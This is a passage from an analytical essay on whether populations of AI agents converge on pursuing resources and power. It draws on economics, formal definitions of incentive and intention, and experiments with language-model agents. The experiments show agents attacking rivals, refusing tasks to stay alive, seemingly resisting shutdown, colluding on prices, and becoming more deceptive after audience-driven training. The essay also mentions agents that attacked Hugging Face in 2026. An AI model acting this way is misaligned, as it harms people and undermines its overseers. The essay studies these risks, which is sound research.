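Heylighen says that natural selection makes animals compete for resources, and he traces wars, coups and the human pursuit of wealth to the same source. So he does not think having many values stops agents from seeking power. He thinks today's language models lack this drive, but warns that AI agents able to copy themselves independently might evolve their own values and compete with people for electricity. His argument is therefore much stronger against the unlimited pursuit of one means than against convergence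 in general.

### When opposed efforts cancel

The sceptic can also argue that agents with opposing goals can cancel out each other's effects in a population. Suppose 100 loggers each cut down ten trees a year, while 50 conservationists each plant 20. Everyone works hard, but the number of trees stays the same.

The efforts cancel because the two groups disagree about the trees themselves. If everyone were a logger, but half wanted timber to build a bridge and half wanted it to barricade the bridge, both groups would still fell trees, even if they never settled whether anyone could cross the river. Conflict over final goals cancels the pursuit of a means only if it gives some agents a reason to oppose that means.

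Economics provides a subtler reason for doubt. Ana, Ben and Chloe each had consistent preferences, but their votes formed a cycle. Something similar can happen when people trade, as Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu proved in the 1970s. Their theorem describes excess demand in an exchange economy, where people trade goods they already own and produce nothing new. Excess demand is the total amount of a good that people want to have at given prices minus the amount that exists.

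A two-person example shows how this can go wrong. A farmer owns 100 sacks of grain and wants exactly 80 kilos of meat, then as much grain as she can keep. A weaver owns 150 kilos of meat and wants exactly 50 sacks of grain, then as much meat as he can keep. Both have consistent preferences. Meat always costs £1 a kilo.

| | Grain at £1 a sack | Grain at £2 a sack |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks the farmer sells to pay for her meat | 80 | 40 |
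| Sacks the weaver wants to buy | 50 | 50 |
| Result | 30 too many | 10 too few |

When the price of grain doubles, a surplus turns into a shortage. The farmer is now richer, so she sells less grain and eats more of it.

If one person owned all the grain and meat and made the same choices as the pair, she would choose 70 sacks of grain and 180 kilos of meat at the lower price, and 110 sacks and 130 kilos at the higher price. Each time, she could have afforded the other combination with money to spare, so no single ranking of the two combinations can explain both choices.

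The general theorem goes much further. With suitable tastes and possessions, a group of consistent people can produce almost any pattern of excess demand that meets three conditions:

- It changes continuously as prices change, without sudden jumps.
- It depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price makes no difference.
- The excess demands for all goods, valued at current prices, add up to zero, because people have to pay for whatever they buy with something they sell.

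If we know only that every agent in a population has consistent preferences and wants more of most things, we can't deduce that their total demand for computing power will fall when its price rises. We would also need to know what they own and how their tastes differ.

The theorem shows that strange patterns of demand can occur, but not that they are common. Becker's random shoppers bought less bread when it cost more because each had £12 to spend whatever the price, but the farmer's income rises with the price of grain. The theorem also doesn't show whether a population will accumulate anything, because it concerns how demand responds to prices in an exchange economy, where the quantity of each good is fixed. Both the farmer and the weaver would accept a free sack of grain at either price.

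Individuals also don't have to be consistent for a market to work. Wayne Shafer and Sonnenschein later showed that prices that balance supply and demand can exist even when people's preferences are circular or incomplete. Gode and Sunder's random bidders captured nearly all the gains from trade. The consistency of a population's members is therefore a poor guide to whether the population will behave in an orderly way.

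### When opposition increases spending

A person with conflicting desires can settle on a compromise before she spends anything. Two rival countries have no shared mind that can do this, and their conflict may lead both to spend more on the same means, as in an arms race.

The economist Gordon Tullock developed a simple model of such contests. Suppose two countries claim an island that is worth 100 to each of them. One wants a naval base there and the other wants a bird sanctuary. Each country's chance of getting the island equals its share of their total military spending. If the first spends a and the second spends b, the first can expect a net gain of

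100 × a/(a + b) − a.

The first country should keep spending until one more unit would add only one unit to its expected gain, which happens when 100b/(a + b)² = 1. The second country faces the same problem, so in equilibrium a = b = 25. Together they spend 50, and each has an even chance of winning, just as it would if both had spent 1.

With n equally placed rivals, total spending is 100(n − 1)/n:

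| Countries claiming the island | Spending by each | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 25 | 50 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 |

As disagreement grows, each country spends less, but total spending rises. The countries' efforts offset each other, so the money is spent without improving anyone's chances. This directly answers the sceptic, because a population with no conflict over the island would spend nothing on it.

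Opposition has this effect only when the rivals care enough. If the second country values the island at 10 instead of 100, the first spends about 8 and the second less than 1. Fighting over the island also uses up resources, so a population in an arms race may pursue weapons intensely and grow poorer. Its stock of weapons grows only if the weapons outlast the contest.

Rivals may also do better by destroying resources than by building them. If two rival camps start with 100 units each and one gains 20, its share of the total rises to about 54.5 per cent. If it instead destroys 20 of the other's units, its share rises to about 55.6 per cent. When destroying takes no more effort than building, both camps may choose to destroy, and the total falls from 200 to 160. Opposed goals therefore increase accumulation mainly where resources are easier to make than to destroy.

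### Do AI systems have consistent preferences?

These arguments apply to animals, people and countries. For a population of AI systems, we also want to know how consistent each system's goals are. Researchers have tried to measure this in large language models.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) listed 500 possible outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to a 10 per cent fall in global poverty. They showed 23 models pairs of these outcomes and made them choose one from each pair. They usually asked each question ten times and swapped the order of the options in case a model favoured the first.

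One test looked for circular preferences, which would let a trader take an agent's money. A model that answered at random would have circular preferences over a quarter of sets of three outcomes, because two of the eight possible patterns of answers form a circle. In the largest models, the figure was below 1 per cent.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether a utility function could predict the models' choices. They gave each outcome an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², to allow for some randomness. The probability that a model prefers x to y is then

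P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 2, y has an average of 1, and each has a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84 per cent of the time. These predictions became more accurate as the language models got larger.

The rankings also partly predicted what the models chose when they could answer freely. When the researchers asked questions such as which painting a model would save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

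In 20 short scenarios, larger models tended to value an intermediate step, such as working hard, according to how likely it was to lead to a good outcome, such as a promotion. The pattern largely disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic, for example by making hard work reduce the chance of promotion. These results suggest that the models valued some things as means.

The researchers also scored each outcome by how much power it would give an AI. Most models had a moderate preference for non-coercive power, but it was no stronger in larger models. Larger models generally had a stronger preference against coercive power. If greater consistency were enough to produce a preference for power, we would expect larger models to prefer both kinds more strongly. But these are stated preferences about short descriptions, and a model that states a preference against power might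 still acquire some during a long task.

### The same question in another format

Changing the format of a question can change a model's answer, as Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025). They gave five leading models 180 questions from international opinion surveys, and reversed the order of the answer options or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation of people's average answers across 15 countries.

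Khan and colleagues found similar instability when they asked models to judge job applicants' cover letters. They rewrote each letter in two versions with opposite cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. Some apparent preferences changed when the models had to explain their reasoning first, or when the prompt described them as a careers coach instead of a hiring manager.

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Khan and colleagues challenged this result by asking the same model to compare lives from 11 countries on a five-point scale with "no preference" in the middle. The model chose the middle every time, but when they removed that option, it again favoured some countries over others.

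The two findings are easier to reconcile than they look, because an agent can choose predictably between options it values equally. A shopper choosing between two identical tins may always take the one on the left, but she wouldn't pay a penny extra for it. Mazeika and colleagues found that models often express indifference by always answering "A" or always answering "B", so they average over both orders of the options. But averaging would not help if a model broke ties by some feature of the options, such as the name of a country.

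The neutral answers don't prove that the model is indifferent either. It may have learned that people disapprove of ranking lives by nationality, and an agent's choices can reveal a preference that it denies. Khan and colleagues tested the neutral option only on human lives, so their result doesn't cover most of the 500 outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues also repeated questions in seven languages and with different wording and labels, and GPT-4o's rankings remained very similar. Khan and colleagues accept that models may have stable preferences in some circumstances.

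Neither study shows how hard a model would pursue what it said it preferred, because neither made the model give up anything to get it. As Thorstad and Gallow pointed out, an agent may not pursue everything it would like to have.

### Systematic and random errors

A model with a stable ranking of outcomes might also act erratically when it tries to achieve one. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error is systematic and how much is random, using the formula

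error = bias² + variance.

Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". For example, one clock is always ten minutes fast, and another is ten minutes fast half the time and ten minutes slow the other half. Both have an average squared error of 100, but the first scores 0 because its error is all bias, and the second scores 1 because its error is all variance.

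They put each question to a model at least 30 times. The tasks included multiple-choice science questions, fixing software bugs, and questions about AI safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family.

Variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This is partly because harder questions tend to require more reasoning. But when the researchers compared a model's longer and shorter attempts at the same question, variance made up a much larger share of the error in the longer ones, even though accuracy was about the same.

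Model size had a mixed effect. On easy questions, variance made up a smaller share of the error in larger Qwen3 models, so their mistakes were less random. On the hardest questions, that share stayed level or rose with size, though the trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these networks were made larger, their systematic error (bias) fell faster than their inconsistency (variance).

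The random share of a model's error can rise even as the amount of random error falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 60 and a variance of 40, and a large one has a squared bias of 5 and a variance of 15. Error-incoherence rises from 40 to 75 per cent, although the large model has less of both kinds of error.

This measure also needs a correct answer to compare the model with, so it shows how reliably a model does what people ask, not whether it has aims of its own. A model could fail a programming task in a different way each time and still have a fixed ranking of outcomes, so these results are compatible with those of Mazeika and colleagues. Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue the wrong goal. They add that bias could dominate if developers train a system towards a badly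 specified objective, but they believe bad specification was not a significant problem in their tasks.

All three studies tested models released in 2025 or earlier, and their results conflict on the effect of model size, so it is risky to extend any of the trends to later systems.

### Do random errors average out?

Even if a single system's behaviour is mostly random, a population of such systems may be quite predictable. For example, when Hägele and colleagues combined o4-mini's answers to the same science question, the variance fell in proportion to the number of answers combined, up to 32, while the bias stayed the same.

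Suppose a system's error consists of a squared bias of 10 and a variance of 90. An observer would reasonably call its behaviour erratic. If we average the outputs of 100 independent copies, the variance falls to 0.9 but the squared bias stays at 10. Random error therefore falls from 90 per cent of the total to about 8 per cent, and the rest is systematic.

The same arithmetic applies to gathering resources. Suppose each agent gains one unit of energy a year on average, but its luck and mistakes vary so much that the standard deviation is ten units. If their gains are independent and roughly normally distributed, we get:

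| Number of agents | Expected total gain | Standard deviation of the total | Chance that the total rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 54% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | Almost 100% |

It would be nearly impossible to tell from one agent's results over a year whether it had a slight tendency to gather energy or none, but ten thousand agents with that tendency would almost certainly end the year with more energy than ten thousand without it.

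As with the copies of Sia, the prediction is weaker if the agents are alike. If the correlation between any two agents' gains is only 0.1, the chance that the total rises never exceeds about 62 per cent, however many agents there are. AI systems may well make related errors, since many are copies of one model or learned from similar data. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models had more similar preferences, and suggest that overlapping training data is the cause. A shared preference for or against gathering resources would not average out.

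Errors can also reduce the average itself. If building a store of energy takes 20 steps and an agent has a 10 per cent chance of ruining the whole attempt at each step, about 1,200 out of 10,000 agents would succeed. If the chance of a ruinous mistake were 1 per cent, about 8,200 would. Hägele and colleagues point out that actions in the world often can't be undone, so this kind of error may be common. It weakens the population-level pattern without removing it, unless the failed attempts use up more resources than the successful ones produce.

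Opposed goals have a different effect from random errors. If 5,000 agents each add a unit to a common store and 5,000 each take one out, the store stays the same size, as it would with a million agents on each side. But if 5,100 each add a unit and 4,900 each take one out, the store grows by 200, even though the agents are almost evenly divided about whether it should grow.

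## Whether the convergent objective has to be intended

A common store grows whenever agents add more to it than they take out, whatever they intend. Some may want a larger store, while others add to it out of habit or by accident. Writers on instrumental convergence disagree about whether intent matters, and in particular about whether a means can be "instrumental" for something that has no goal.

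### Four bakers with savings

Suppose four bakers each have £20,000 in the bank, for different reasons:

- Aware of the aim: Rosa keeps the money in case her oven breaks, and tells anyone who asks.
- A reason without awareness: Tom sincerely believes that he has never got round to spending his. But he started spending when he insured his oven, and stopped when the insurance lapsed.
- Selected because it helped: Priya saves a tenth of her takings because her grandmother did, and has never wondered why. Most bakeries without such a habit closed in the last recession.
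- By-product: Leo hates shopping, so his money piles up.

An outcome is intended if it is among an agent's reasons for acting, whether or not the agent knows it. So Rosa and Tom intend to have a reserve, while Priya only intends to follow a family custom. The usefulness of a reserve explains why bakeries with that custom are still open, but it doesn't explain anything about Leo. Training can select for behavior as the recession did, and this happened with Arbital's program, which came to act as if it sought computing power.

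Being aware of an aim is different from being able to feel anything. This awareness requires only that the agent can represent the aim and reason about it. A scheduling program that lists "keep the server running" among its objectives and checks its plans against them might meet that standard and feel nothing. A newborn baby can feel pain without having any aim in mind. Written reasoning, such as that of the AI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, is therefore evidence about whether an agent is aware of its aims, but not about whether it feels anything.

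### Gaining by changing something

Two definitions from computer science make these distinctions more exact. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw decisions as diagrams in which an arrow means that one thing affects another. One of their examples is an algorithm that chooses which posts to show a user and tries to get as many clicks as possible:

posts → opinions → clicks

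A second arrow runs straight from posts to clicks, because some posts attract clicks whatever the user thinks. The algorithm has an "instrumental control incentive" on the user's opinions if it gains or loses clicks through its effect on them. Formally, there is such an incentive on X if, for every policy that is best for the agent, some alternative decision d gives

E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U].

Here U is the number of clicks and X is the user's opinions. U(X_d) is the number of clicks the algorithm would get from the posts it actually shows if the user had the opinions that decision d would have produced.

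Suppose a calm user clicks on 30 of every 100 posts and an angry user clicks on 50. Angry posts make users angry, and they also get five extra clicks per 100 posts from anyone. The algorithm therefore gets 55 clicks by showing angry posts and 30 by showing mild ones. If angry posts left the user's opinions as mild posts would have, they would get only 35 clicks. Changing the user's opinions therefore accounts for 20 of the 25 extra clicks, which gives the algorithm an incentive to change them.

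Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the algorithm for the clicks that a separate model predicts the original user would have made. Angry posts then score 35 regardless of how the user's opinions change. That is still more than 30, so in this example the algorithm keeps showing angry posts and the user still becomes angry, though the anger is now a by-product rather than a means.

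They also prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on something only if arrows lead from the decision to that thing and from there to the agent's utility. The opinions a user held before seeing any posts also affect clicks, but the algorithm cannot change them, so it has no such incentive on them. The arrows don't show how strong an incentive is, and drawing them requires knowing what causes what.

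### Why the agent acted

An incentive concerns what the best policy would gain, which may not be why a particular agent acted. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention in terms of the agent's reasons. An agent intends to cause an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under some other action would make that other action just as good. In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car:

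fire → insurance payment → Bob's utility

Another arrow runs from the fire to the car and stops there, because Bob doesn't care about the car. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to him and the garage 40, so lighting the fire is worth 60 and doing nothing is worth 0. If the insurer were certain to pay anyway, doing nothing would be worth 100 and Bob would not light the fire, so he intends to get the payment. If something else were certain to destroy the car, doing nothing would still be worth 0 and he would still light the fire, so he foresees the loss of the car but does not intend it.

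In symbols, Bob chooses action a over action b. He intends an outcome Y if

E[U given a] ≤ E[U given b, with Y as it would be under a],

and if Y includes nothing that the inequality could do without. The second condition stops us from adding the car to the payment and calling both intended.

Ward and colleagues prove that intention requires the same path of arrows as an instrumental control incentive. An agent can still have one without the other, because the diagram for intention has to represent what the agent believes. If Bob had forgotten about his insurance and burned down the garage because he likes fires, he would still have had an incentive to get the payment, but he would not have intended to get it.

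An agent can intend means as well as ends. A robot that sets out to fetch coffee has to find beans, work the espresso machine and stop people from switching it off. It intends each of these, because it could skip any step whose result was guaranteed. So on this definition, an agent that plans intends the means on Bostrom's list when it pursues them for the reasons he gives. The definition doesn't require the agent to be able to report its reasons, so it covers Tom as well as Rosa.

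### Taking away the usefulness

Both definitions rely on a path from an action to a means and from the means to a goal. We can break the first link by guaranteeing the agent the means whatever it does, and the second by making the means useless for the goal. An agent that gathers a resource only because it is useful should stop in both cases.

How quickly the behaviour changes is evidence of where it came from. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently. In one example, a mouse is on ice, with cheese on its right 90 per cent of the time and on its left otherwise. The mouse slips and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time. It gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it tries to go right, and 0.3 if it tries to go left. If the cheese is usually on the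 left instead, and the mouse knows this, it will go left.

A thermostat does not adapt when its actions start to have different effects. If someone replaces its heater with a cooler, it will keep switching the cooler on whenever the room gets cold. Its designers would have built it differently had they known it would control a cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent, but not the thermostat alone. A rock that happens to block a pipe would not change if the pipe were wider, and nobody designed it to fit.

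This suggests a test for population-level convergence. We make the means useless and see whether the behaviour changes at once, only after retraining or selection, or never. The table applies the test to the coffee robot, to one of Alchian's surviving firms, to a self-copying program like those in *Computational Life*, and to Leo.

| System | Means | Why it stops being useful | What we should expect |
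|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that plans | Staying switched on | Another robot will bring the coffee if this one is off | It stops resisting at once |
| Firm that saves out of habit | A cash reserve | The government covers every loss | It goes on saving, but firms that don't save may replace it |
| Self-copying program | A chip's built-in copying instruction | The instruction stops working | It goes on issuing the instruction, but programs that copy in another way may replace it |
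| Leo | Savings | He gets an oven that cannot break | He goes on saving |

The test separates the robot from the firm and the program, and all three from Leo. Rosa and Tom would both start spending as soon as their ovens were safe, so the test doesn't separate them, and we would have to ask them instead.

The second result can take a very long time to appear. Suppose 90 per cent of firms save and grow by 4 per cent a year. The others save nothing and, now that the government covers their losses, grow by 6 per cent. The savers will still make up 88 per cent of firms after ten years and will not fall below half until year 116. Someone who watched for only a decade might reasonably conclude that the habit had nothing to do with its usefulness. If saving cost the firms nothing, selection would not work against it, and the habit might last indefinitely.

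Ward and colleagues discuss an AI agent that learned to play the video game CoinRun on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and carried on to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for what it did. Agents trained with coins in many different places did change course to collect them.

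### Where the test can mislead

The agent has to know that the means has become useless. A mouse that doesn't know what has happened to the cheese will keep going right, so "at once" must mean as soon as the agent finds out.

An agent may also have several reasons for the same action. Ward and colleagues imagine a woman who donates to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to get a tax deduction. Suppose each benefit is worth 20 to her and the donation costs 10, so donating is worth 50. If her friends stopped being impressed, donating would still be worth 30 and she would carry on, although impressing them was one of her reasons. The definition therefore considers the benefits together. If she could have any two of them without donating, keeping her money would be worth 40, so she would still donate. If she could have all three without donating, keeping her money would be worth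 60 and she would stop, so she intends all three.

A more serious difficulty is that people sometimes want a means for its own sake. A miser will go on working for money that no longer buys anything, so on the removal test he looks like Leo. We can tell them apart by breaking the other link, so that each is certain to have the same money whatever he does. The miser would then have no reason to work for it, whereas Leo would hate shopping just as much. The miser intends to have the money, but not as a means. Similarly, some of Merton's officials had come to value a rule that no longer served its purpose.

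It can also be hard to change the usefulness of something without changing anything else. Ward and colleagues asked the language model GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When they named the explosive and added that the user already knew how to make it, GPT-4 refused. Taken at face value, this means GPT-4 had translated the instructions in order to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until it was given the explosive's name, or that the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

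It is unclear whether trained AI systems should be classed with the mouse or the thermostat. Kenton and colleagues say that most systems trained by trial and error will not adapt after training, because it fixes how they choose actions. Ward and colleagues in effect reply that a language model can adapt to what it reads. For example, GPT-4 told a user who feared he was having a heart attack to call for help and not to treat himself, but when he added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to chew an aspirin. A system that passes the test for a means it understands could still fail it for one that training has made habitual.

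Behaviour that looks like the pursuit of a convergent means may have a different cause. *Model Incrimination* points out that an AI system may do something worrying because it is confused, so the behaviour alone does not establish a harmful intention. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda concluded that some language models that seemed to be protecting themselves from shutdown were probably unsure which instructions took priority. But even a confused system may try to stay on as a means of finishing its task.

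### Does "instrumental" require a goal?

Priya's habit of keeping a reserve helped her bakery survive, but that is not why she has the habit. Whether her reserve is "instrumental" depends partly on how we define the word, but each definition has consequences.

The argument for requiring a goal is that a means has to be a means to something. Priya doesn't save to keep her bakery open, and the market that closed her competitors has no goals. Calling her reserve instrumental could also lead to false predictions. If the bank closed, Rosa would look for another way to protect herself, such as insurance. An observer who assumed that Priya was also pursuing security would expect the same of her, but she might stop saving, since she has no idea that she needs protection.

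Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), objects to attributing instrumental goals even to a machine that has a final goal. In his framework, an agent's only motive is its utility function, so he would replace Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and Bostrom's "instrumental goals" with "unintended instrumental actions". He worries that people will picture the drives as separate motives that might conflict with the utility function. A machine built to calculate pi would take people's computers only because this increases its utility. A machine whose utility rises with human health and well-being would not take anything if doing so made people worse off.

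Hibbard's warning is useful, though Omohundro had already said that a drive is a tendency and not an urge. But Hibbard's new term creates a problem, because "unintended" refers only to the designers' intentions. The machine takes the computers in order to calculate more digits, so on Ward's definition it does intend to take them. The term also has no clear meaning for bacteria or family bakeries, which have no designers.

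However, one can argue that the pattern is enough for prediction, whether or not the agents intend it. Omohundro and Bostrom wanted to predict what a machine would do without knowing its goals, and Alchian's economist could predict where the traffic would go without knowing anything about the travellers. If surviving bakeries nearly always have reserves, a forecaster may not need to know why.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance" supports this view. Taking this stance towards something means predicting its behaviour by treating it as having beliefs and desires, as we considered doing with the committee of Ana, Ben and Chloe. Taking the physical stance instead means working out what it will do from the laws that govern its parts. Someone who treated every baker in town as prudent would predict most of their bank balances correctly, without having to decide whether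 Priya is really prudent.

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) proposes checking instead whether a system's physical workings are consistent with its having beliefs and goals. But consistency is very easy to achieve if we may choose any beliefs and goals and look only at what the system does. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) treat a system as if it believed it was in a certain environment and was trying to maximise the probability of some kind of success. They prove that every system has at least one such interpretation, though it may be trivial. For example, we can treat a rock as believing that success is equally likely whatever it does, so no action would be better than lying still.

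Some of these interpretations fit much more tightly. We can treat a vending machine as believing that it will succeed only if it turns its coil whenever someone inserts a coin. Its actual behaviour is then the only rational behaviour. McGregor and colleagues prove that such an interpretation exists for every system that does not act at random, and for no others. They accept that one system can have several interpretations, because they regard the intentional stance as an observer's choice. But if we can describe almost anything as pursuing a goal, describing a population as pursuing resources gives us no reason to expect it to keep gathering them when conditions change.

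Kenton's definition is stricter because it requires the system to adapt. Priya would not adapt if reserves became useless, but the town's bakeries as a whole eventually would, because those that spent their money would outgrow the others. If a thermostat together with its designers is an agent, the bakeries together with the market that selects them might be one too. Those who think "instrumental" requires a goal can answer that a market, unlike the designers who expected the thermostat to keep the room warm, has no expectations.

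The pattern is enough for prediction as long as conditions stay the same, but when they change, we also need to know what produced the pattern. Suppose a town has 400 bakeries, with 100 owners like each of the four bakers, and each owner has saved £20,000, for a total of £8 million. The council then promises to replace any oven that breaks. The owners like Rosa and Tom soon spend their reserves, and the total falls to £4 million. Those like Priya keep theirs until competitors replace them, which may take decades, and those like Leo keep theirs for good. A forecaster who knew only that every bakery had savings could not have predicted how far the total would fall.

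## What populations of AI agents have done

Researchers have to change a group's conditions and watch what happens to learn why it behaves as it does. This is fairly easy with AI agents, because researchers write the rules of the agents' world and can run it again. Most of the evidence so far comes from small simulations with language models, but in July 2026 a much larger group of agents attacked a real company. Nobody designed any of these cases to test population-level convergence, so for each one we have to work out what kind of goals the agents had and what made them act alike.

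### A world with food and death

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language model agents on a 30-by-30 grid modelled on Sugarscape, a 1990s simulation of foraging creatures. An agent spends 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, gains 50 by reaching a food source, and dies when its energy runs out. It can give energy to another agent, kill one and take its energy, or spend 150 units to reproduce. The basic prompt listed these rules but gave the agents no aim, not even survival.

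In a run with plenty of food, where sharing and attacking were impossible, agents based on GPT-4o-mini reproduced freely and their number grew exponentially over 200 steps, although nobody had told them to expand the population. Selection probably had little to do with this, because every new agent ran on the same model with the same basic prompt. The model tended to choose reproduction when it was on the list of options.

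In a later run with a limit of 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared a lot of energy, attacked occasionally and kept exploring even when they had plenty. GPT-4.1-mini agents rarely shared, and they settled beside the food once they had plenty of energy and could no longer reproduce. A population of agents like the GPT-4.1-mini ones would stop accumulating energy when it had enough.

Masumori and Ikegami ran trials in which two agents each had 20 units of energy and there was no food. They then repeated the trials with one sentence added to the prompt, which told the agent that it was a player in a simulation game.

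| Model | Attacked, standard prompt | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, standard prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 0% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Five of the eight models never attacked. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 do not easily fit that pattern. The samples are also small. The percentages and their spread are consistent with six trials for each model and prompt, which would mean that GPT-4o went from five attacks to one. If the extra sentence had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 8 per cent of the time.

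In another experiment, the agents were given the task of collecting a treasure to the north within 20 steps. When the way was safe, seven of the eight models always set off for it. When they had to cross poison that would soon kill them, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku complied only a third of the time, while GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always did.

These refusals don't look much like the behavior of Omohundro's chess robot, which protects itself to win more games. An agent that valued its life only as a means to the treasure would gain nothing by staying alive without reaching it. Refusing makes more sense if the agent valued survival for its own sake or avoided death out of habit. But the three models that always crossed got only about half as far as they did on the safe path, apparently because the poison killed them. An agent that foresaw this might instead have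 refused because the trip was pointless.

Apart from the treasure task, the prompt gave these agents no goals. But the models had learned from human writing, which Masumori and Ikegami suggest is full of reasoning about how to survive. If so, the agents resemble Priya, who saves because her grandmother did. Natural selection would have shaped their behavior indirectly, through what people wrote about staying alive, without any selection among the agents themselves. A useful further experiment would describe the same rules without evoking living things, using "accounts" that "close" instead of agents that die. An agent that planned ahead should behave much the same, whereas one that was imitating stories about survival might not.

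### Sellers that avoid a price war

A pricing agent has a much clearer goal. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two language models set prices for rival firms. In each period, each agent set a price, then saw both prices and how much its own firm could sell. The agents' instructions were to maximise their firm's long-term profit and did not mention cooperating, retaliating or avoiding price wars. The agents could communicate only through their prices, and nobody told them that the competitor was also a program.

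Prices quickly settled well above the competitive level, where each firm's price would be its best response to the other's if they competed only once. Economists call this autonomous algorithmic collusion, which *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) defines as high prices that algorithms produce even though nobody designed them to collude.

Suppose two shops each earn £50 a day at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns £80 that day, but its rival cuts prices too and both earn £20 a day from then on. Compared with keeping its price high, the shop that undercut is £30 ahead after the first day, level after the second and behind from the third. An agent that cares about long-term profit and expects retaliation should therefore keep its price high, even without an agreement.

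Fish and colleagues looked for this reasoning in what the agents wrote before setting their prices. They compared two versions of the instructions, one repeating that long-term profit was what mattered and the other mentioning that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but under the first version prices were higher, profits were close to a monopolist's, and the agents wrote more about avoiding price wars.

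To test whether concern about price wars affected the prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation, replaced an agent's latest reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars taken from another session, and resumed the simulation. The agent then set substantially higher prices. This is better evidence about an agent's reasons than a written explanation alone, which could have been made up afterwards. The main results also held when demand was noisy, when the two firms used different pricing agents, and with GPT-5.2, a more recent model.

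Each agent's goal was consistent, but the two goals partly conflicted. A customer who went to one firm was lost to the other, though both firms did better when prices were high. So the study supports a version of the coalition route in which the agents don't have to form a coalition. Each agent keeps its price up because of what it expects the other to do, and high prices are a means to profit for both. The extra profit comes from customers, and the market as a whole usually loses because high prices prevent some sales that would have benefited both buyer and seller.

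Sellers can also avoid competing by dividing the market between them, and *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that language models did so when each firm could sell several products. Suppose there are two products that cost nothing to make, and the price of each is £12 minus £1 for every unit on the market. If two firms compete in both products, each firm does best by making four units of each product, so the price is £4 and each firm earns £32. If each firm takes one product instead, it makes six units, sells them at £6 and earns £36.

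### Training on whatever the audience likes

Pricing agents respond to competition while their models stay the same, but competition can also shape the models if developers train them on whatever wins. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in this way to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated readers with different personalities chose between them. One training method reinforced whatever had produced the more popular version. The other also taught the model to predict the readers' comments.

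El and Zou then used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content in what the models wrote before and after training. These are the results for the second method:

| Share of messages with | Qwen, before | Qwen, after | Llama, before | Llama, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Populist language in election messages | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
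| Disinformation in election messages | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour in posts | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Disinformation in posts | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Nine of the ten figures rose, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description did not mention the material. The exception was disinformation in Llama's posts, which fell by more than a quarter.

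The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look clearer than it was. It pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing, but the tables show that the two figures come from different training methods. The 14 per cent is also a relative increase, from about 23 misleading pitches in 1,000 to 26. For elections, the abstract pairs Llama's gain in votes with Qwen's increases in disinformation and populism.

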